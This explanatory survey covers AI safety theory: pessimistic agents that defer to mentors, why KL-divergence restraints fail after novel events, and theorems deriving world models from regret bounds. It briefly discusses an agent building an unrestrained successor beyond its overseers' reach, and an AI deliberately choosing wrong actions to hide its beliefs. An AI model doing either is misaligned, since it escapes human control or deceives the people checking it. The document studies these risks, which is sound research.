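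In a 2020 forum post with the same title, Michael Cohen wrote that it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. In a comment, alignment researcher Rohin Shah similarly doubted that a method that ignores what people value could be safe enough to exclude every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

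The post also addresses delayed harm, distinguishing the event "a fire has started" from the event "the agent has taken an action that will probably start a fire." To prevent the action, the theorem has to cover the second event, which may be much harder to recognize. The same is true of Golden Handcuffs, where a longer program for E means a larger L.

### How a new event can weaken a constraint

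Developers often restrain a language model during reinforcement learning by penalizing it for departing from a base model trained to imitate human text. The usual measure of this departure is KL divergence, the average evidence that an output from the trained model gives that it came from that model rather than the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restraint can fail when something new happens.

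The theorem concerns an ideal base model that predicts people's actions by considering every program that could produce them. Suppose a simple event E has never occurred. One of these programs imitates people until E occurs and then maximizes reward. The training data can't make this program less probable relative to ordinary imitation, because both have made the same predictions so far. If describing the change takes an extra 60 bits, the base model gives the new behavior a probability of at least 2^(−60). An agent that switches to earning nearly maximal reward after E has a total KL divergence from the base model of at most 60 bits over the rest of its run.

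A limit above 60 bits therefore wouldn't prevent the switch, even if no person would behave that way. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The same fact about simple events makes the Golden Handcuffs agent more cautious. Its models assign some probability to a new event leading to −L, so the agent avoids the event. Under a KL penalty, the fact gives an agent more freedom, because the ideal imitator assigns some probability to people behaving differently after a new event.

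The researchers looked for signs of this in Mixtral, a language model. They trained it to play a teacher talking with a student, with the original Mixtral as the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1. With a KL limit of about 29 bits for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the base model also gave silence a high probability, so further silences added little.

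An automated judge preferred the original teacher in 88.7 percent of comparisons. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence's simplicity doesn't come from earning a high reward. It does show that a model can switch to a simple behavior and stay there with only a small total divergence. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the limit, silence was at least as common, even though the average divergence per word fell.

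The proposed remedy is an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of its leading models. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person for help. If the leading models include the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person's actual probability of taking it. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

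### From the ideal agent to a real one

Golden Handcuffs isn't computable, so engineers could build only an approximation. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies the handover rule when a learned model replaces the ideal one, for runs of a fixed length. If the learned model's probabilities are off by at most b, its values can be off by up to (L + 1)b. To be sure of never missing a necessary handover, the designer can raise the threshold by this amount.

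With a large L, this precaution can prevent the agent from ever acting on its own. The agent's value can't exceed 1, so it is never more than 2 above the original threshold of −1. If L is a million and b is 0.001, the new threshold is about 999, and a mentor is always in control. With that L, the agent can act on its own only if b is below about two in a million. Such a small b is especially hard to achieve in rare situations, because a model with a small average error in training can have an error a thousand times as large, measured by KL divergence, in a situation that arises in one run out of a thousand.

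Even an approximation that hands control to a mentor at exactly the right times may be unsafe when it acts on its own. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments. In one, the first action succeeds and the second fails; in the other, the reverse is true. The two actions have equal value for the ideal agent, which happens to pick the first. The learned approximation slightly overrates the second action and picks it. Both agents expect a reward of about one half, and neither calls a mentor. But if the first environment is the true one, the ideal agent succeeds and the approximation fails. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, but it means that an approximation needs its own proof.

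Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that even a computable version of the agent couldn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would avoid being the first to achieve something beneficial. If a simple program can recognize a cure for some disease, but no mentor can produce one, a large L prevents the agent from producing one. More capable or adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they were safe.

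The theorem also doesn't limit what the mentors do, so the designer has to trust them not to cause a catastrophe. That trust is harder to justify because each mentor inherits the situation left by the agent and the other mentors, like the person in Taylor's example who takes over a half-built reactor.

The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint. A mentor who took control of the original agent could then still be unable to stop the new one. Building a successor is an event, so a large enough L would keep the optimizing policy from being the first to do it. But mentors who write software may start new programs every day, and telling a dangerous successor from an ordinary one could take a very long program.

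## Deriving an agent's world model from a regret bound

Ebtekar and Cohen start from a particular design and prove how it will behave. Other researchers assume that an agent behaves well and prove what it must contain, which depends on the tasks. The headline program needs only two click counts and a comparison to have low regret on one simple task, but an agent that can achieve many different goals in the same environment must contain much more information about that environment.

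The "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than the claim people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The theorem's "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

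Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent satisfies a regret bound for a large enough variety of goals, someone who sees only its choices can work out how its environment responds to each action.

### Goals made of steps

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other.

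The agent receives a goal instead of a reward function. The goal is made of subgoals, each of which is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, in the next step or eventually. The depth of a sequence of subgoals is the number of subgoals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

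The agent chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time. δ therefore limits the agent's regret, measured as a share of the best achievable success rate.

### Reading probabilities from choices

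Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P. To find P from the robot's choices, we give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first, then push the closed door 50 times and have it open at most k times.
- Turn right first, then push the closed door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first turn is a bet on which result is more likely. If k is 0, turning right is usually the better bet, and if k is 50, turning left is certain to win. We raise k one step at a time and note the value at which the robot first turns left. Dividing this value by 50 gives an estimate of P.

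If P is 0.5, the choices near the switch are:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Turn if δ = 0 | Turn if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 24% | 76% | Right | Right |
| 23 | 34% | 66% | Right | Either |
| 24 | 44% | 56% | Right | Either |
| 25 | 56% | 44% | Left | Either |
| 26 | 66% | 34% | Left | Either |
| 27 | 76% | 24% | Left | Left |

With δ = 0, the robot switches at 25, so the estimate is exactly 0.5. With δ = 0.5, a left turn shows only that "at most k" is at least half as likely as the alternative. The robot can then switch anywhere from 23 to 27, so the estimate lies between 0.46 and 0.54.

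The general proof works the same way. If the agent switches at k*, the chance of k* or fewer successes and the chance of k* or more are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of being t or more standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. Together, these facts mean that k* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean. For m attempts, the mean is mP and the standard deviation is √(mP(1 − P)). Each attempt takes two subgoals, one to get into position and act and one for the result, and the first turn adds another, so n = 2m + 1. The error in the estimate is therefore at most

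√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101 (50 pushes), the bound is about 0.07 at δ = 0 and 0.10 at δ = 0.5. It is looser than the exact calculation because it has to hold for every value of P, n and δ.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The procedure uses only the agent's first action for each goal, and the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions.

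### Long goals and rare events

Longer goals can compensate for a low success rate. An agent that achieves 1 percent of the best possible success rate on every goal of depth 10,001 has the same error bound, 0.07, as a perfect agent at depth 101.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. With 50 pushes, an optimal robot turns left at k = 0 whenever P is below about 1.4 percent, so the estimate is zero. To guarantee an estimate within 10 percent of the true value when P = 0.001, the bound requires goals with about 200,000 subgoals. An agent can therefore satisfy a regret bound for fairly long goals without knowing that an action occasionally causes serious damage.

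The premise also becomes much harder to meet as goals get longer. Suppose the door opens half the time but the robot acts as if P were 0.53. With 5,000 pushes and k = 2,600, it turns right because it expects about 2,650 openings. The chance of more than 2,600 is about 0.2 percent, so the robot almost always fails at a goal it could almost always have achieved. An agent with a fixed error in its knowledge will therefore violate any regret bound with δ below 1 once the goals are long enough. For that reason, the theorem can guarantee an accurate model, but real agents will rarely meet its premise.

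Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't meet the regret bound. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models with a simpler procedure, in which an agent chooses whether to bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, an agent that finds 20 successes in a row about as likely as 10 failures in a row must put the chance of success at about 0.62.

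For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of nominal depth 10 to 0.031 with depth 200, and didn't improve after that. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 with the longest goals. The remaining error was presumably due to the limits of what the agents had learned. All of them learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has, but not that agents without an explicit model develop one.

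### When no model is necessary

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve in the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, one cannot bound any single transition probability from its choices.

For example, suppose two buttons can each light a lamp, and the agent presses button A when someone asks for light. This shows that A is at least as likely to work as B, but both buttons might work 90 percent of the time or 10 percent. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

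The goals also have to be varied. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies policies that are optimal for a single reward function and notes that they don't contain full information about the environment. For example, a bird that always steps on the best lever doesn't reveal how often the other levers release seeds.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see

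The figure of 0.10 for δ = 0.5 depends on the agent choosing without randomness. A robot that tosses a coin to decide its first turn has a 50 percent chance of success whatever k is, as long as it then completes its pushes. This is at least half of the best possible chance, so the robot satisfies the regret bound for these goals with δ = 0.5 even though it knows nothing about the door.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a model can still be recovered from an agent that randomizes its choices if δ is below 0.5. The procedure finds where the agent becomes more likely to turn left than right. For P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

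The result also holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because only the agent's first turn takes any knowledge. After that, a blind robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door 50 times by accident, so it may achieve the goal without ever finding out.

This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment and have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent needn't know the underlying environment, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. He also shows that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough to recover the model, and the error then shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

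### Recovering causes

Transition probabilities don't always show what causes what within a single state. Suppose an agent observes rain and wet streets at the same moments. It can plan well in this environment without knowing which causes the other. But if someone starts hosing down the streets, an agent that needs to predict rain has to know that wet streets don't cause it.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that can cope with such changes. The agent makes one decision. Someone may change the environment by setting or altering any of its variables, or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows about the change but can't retrain. If its regret is at most δ after every such change, an observer who knows its utility function can use its decisions under these changes to work out an approximate causal model of everything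 that influences its utility. For small δ, the error in this model grows in proportion to δ.

For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients she can't test. Her utility is 1 if she treats a sick patient or leaves a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. We tell her that an accident has infected a random share m of her patients, and we raise m until she starts treating everyone. If a share q was already sick, the total share is m + (1 − m)q, and she should switch when it reaches one half. If she switches at m = 0.375, then q is 0.2.

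We then repeat the test after exposing all the patients to a chemical. If the doctor now switches at one sixth, she must expect 40 percent of exposed patients to be sick before the accident. Since we exposed the patients ourselves, if the doctor is correct, the chemical causes the disease and isn't just more common among people who would have been sick anyway.

*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains why an agent has to know more than the direct causes of its utility. To control its utility despite disturbances, it must also know what affects those causes, and so on. Richens and Everitt prove the converse too, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret after such disturbances.

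The theorem holds for almost all environments, but not for finely balanced ones. If a variable changes only the spread of outcomes and not their average, it may never affect the best decision, in which case the agent's choices can't reveal it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables on which its utility depends. This assumption fits a doctor making a diagnosis better than a robot moving through a building. The researchers expect a similar result for agents that act on their environment.

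### Starting from average regret

A selection theorem derives an agent's internal structure from its performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several that assume only low average regret over a set of tasks and allow agents to choose at random.

The proofs turn each task into a bet on whether some event will happen. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w. Its chance of success is 0.8 − 0.6w, which is lower than the best possible chance by a share of 0.75w. An average regret of 0.03 on such bets therefore means the agent bets wrongly 4 percent of the time. If the event has a probability of 0.51, the same regret allows the wrong bet 76 percent of the time, so low regret is very little evidence of what an agent knows when the odds are nearly even.

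When the agent sees the full state, these bets again reveal the transition probabilities. With m attempts per goal and average regret r, one version of the bound limits the average error to about

2/√m + r/0.75,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/m. For m = 10,000 and r = 0.03, this is about 0.06. Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second. The robot that acts as if the door opened 53 percent of the time shows why. It makes a serious mistake only when k is between 50 and 53 percent of the number of pushes. If we test all values of k equally often, its average regret stays at about 0.03, however long the goals are, and so does its error. Average regret is a more realistic premise than a bound for every goal, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

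When the agent doesn't see the full state, Nayebi asks whether its bets reveal the probabilities it should assign to future observations. Simple bets aren't enough, because an agent may correctly bet on an event whether it gives the event a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Instead, the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose we offer ten lotteries, with chances of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. If the agent prefers betting on the event to entering each of the first seven, we estimate the event's probability at 0.7. If the agent has no regret, the typical error of these estimates is at most 0.05.

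This is consistent with the recovery of a model from a blind agent because the two results use different goals. Cifuentes states goals in terms of the true states, while Nayebi tests only predictions about observations. Two environments with different hidden states can produce the same observations, so testing such predictions cannot distinguish them.

Even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two levers each release seeds half the time. They might always succeed and fail together, or one might succeed exactly when the other fails. An agent that can step on only one lever at a time gets seeds half the time in both cases.

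### What the agent has to remember

An agent that can't see everything may need to remember what it has seen. Nayebi considers two histories that end with the same observation but have opposite best bets. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after the other. If the agent has the same memory in both cases, it must bet the same way, and its average regret over the two is at least 0.375. The agent can achieve lower regret only if its memory differs between the two histories.

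An agent whose tasks depend on lasting hidden conditions therefore needs some memory of them. Nayebi compares such memories to emotions, which also affect behavior across many tasks. The theorem shows only that the memories must differ when the best bets differ, and the paper makes no claim about subjective experience.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to agents that know their goal but have to infer which version of the environment they are in. Its first theorem concerns two versions that require different actions in the same state. If an agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory when it reaches that state must usually differ between them. Suppose the agent always reaches the state, a wrong action loses at least 0.5, and the agent is within 0.05 of the best value in both versions. Ignoring discounting, it then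 takes a wrong action at most 10 percent of the time in each version. The total variation distance between the distributions of its memory in the two versions is therefore at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers illustrate this with a maze called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. In half the episodes, the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. After training, an agent without memory reached the right end in 19 percent of episodes, often failing because it hesitated at the fork. An agent that saw its last few steps succeeded in 88 percent, and two agents with a learned memory succeeded in 75 and 78 percent.

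Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. Its accuracy was no better than chance on the agents' first visit to the fork. When they returned to the fork after trying an arm, its accuracy rose to 97–100 percent for agents with memory but stayed at 50 percent for the agent without memory.

The corridor gives no evidence about the controls, so no agent can choose well in both versions of the maze when it first reaches the fork. The theorem's assumption of near-optimal behavior therefore fails in this maze, much as a regret bound fails for Kosoy's two buttons. The experiment supports the general idea that agents need memory, but it doesn't directly test the theorem.

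Under a second theorem, the probabilities of the agent's next states can be recovered from its memory, but only if the memory is sufficient to predict the value of every action for a suitable set of test goals. The test goals are designed so that these values depend directly on what happens next, so the premise is close to the conclusion. The premise also doesn't follow from low regret on the agent's ordinary tasks. In ForkWorld, using one agent's memory reduced errors in predicting the next state at the fork from 46 to 17 percent, and using another's reduced them from 48 to 28 percent.

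### A model in the policy

In the 2025 theorem, "agent" means a policy, the rule that gives an action for every goal and history. The theorem shows that this rule contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that some part of the agent stores a model or that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it would resemble a model of the environment.

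Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look directly for the parts of a network that represent its environment. For instance, they try to read the state of a game from a network's internal activity, then alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change accordingly. This can also reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't use well. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly has high regret, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

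Richens and colleagues hope that extracting models from capable agents will make AI safer, because several safety proposals need an accurate model to check an AI's plans. Before relying on an extracted model, someone would have to confirm that the agent meets the regret bound. That requires knowing the best possible success rate, which depends on the same probabilities the procedure is meant to recover. A designer could let the robot push the door many times and measure how often it succeeds, but it would be simpler to estimate the probabilities directly by counting how often the door opens.

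The designer could instead assume that the agent acts consistently on its own beliefs. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. This could reveal what an AI expects, but only if the AI tries to achieve the goals in the test. An AI that deliberately chose the wrong actions would give a false picture of its beliefs.

### Goals the agent wasn't given

The theorem does not cover what the agent does when nobody gives it a goal. Two agents could respond identically to every goal in the test, and so contain the same model, yet one might do nothing when left alone while the other pursues a goal of its own. An agent that learned the wrong goal in training, like the mouse that always ran to the corner, may still have an accurate model of its environment.

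The goals in the proof leave the agent a lot of freedom even while it pursues them, because they set no deadline and don't limit what it does between one push of the door and the next. A robot could spend years on some other project between pushes and still have no regret, as long as it always came back to the door. Finding an accurate model in an agent is evidence of what the agent could achieve, but not of what it will try to do, because such a model helps with almost any objective.
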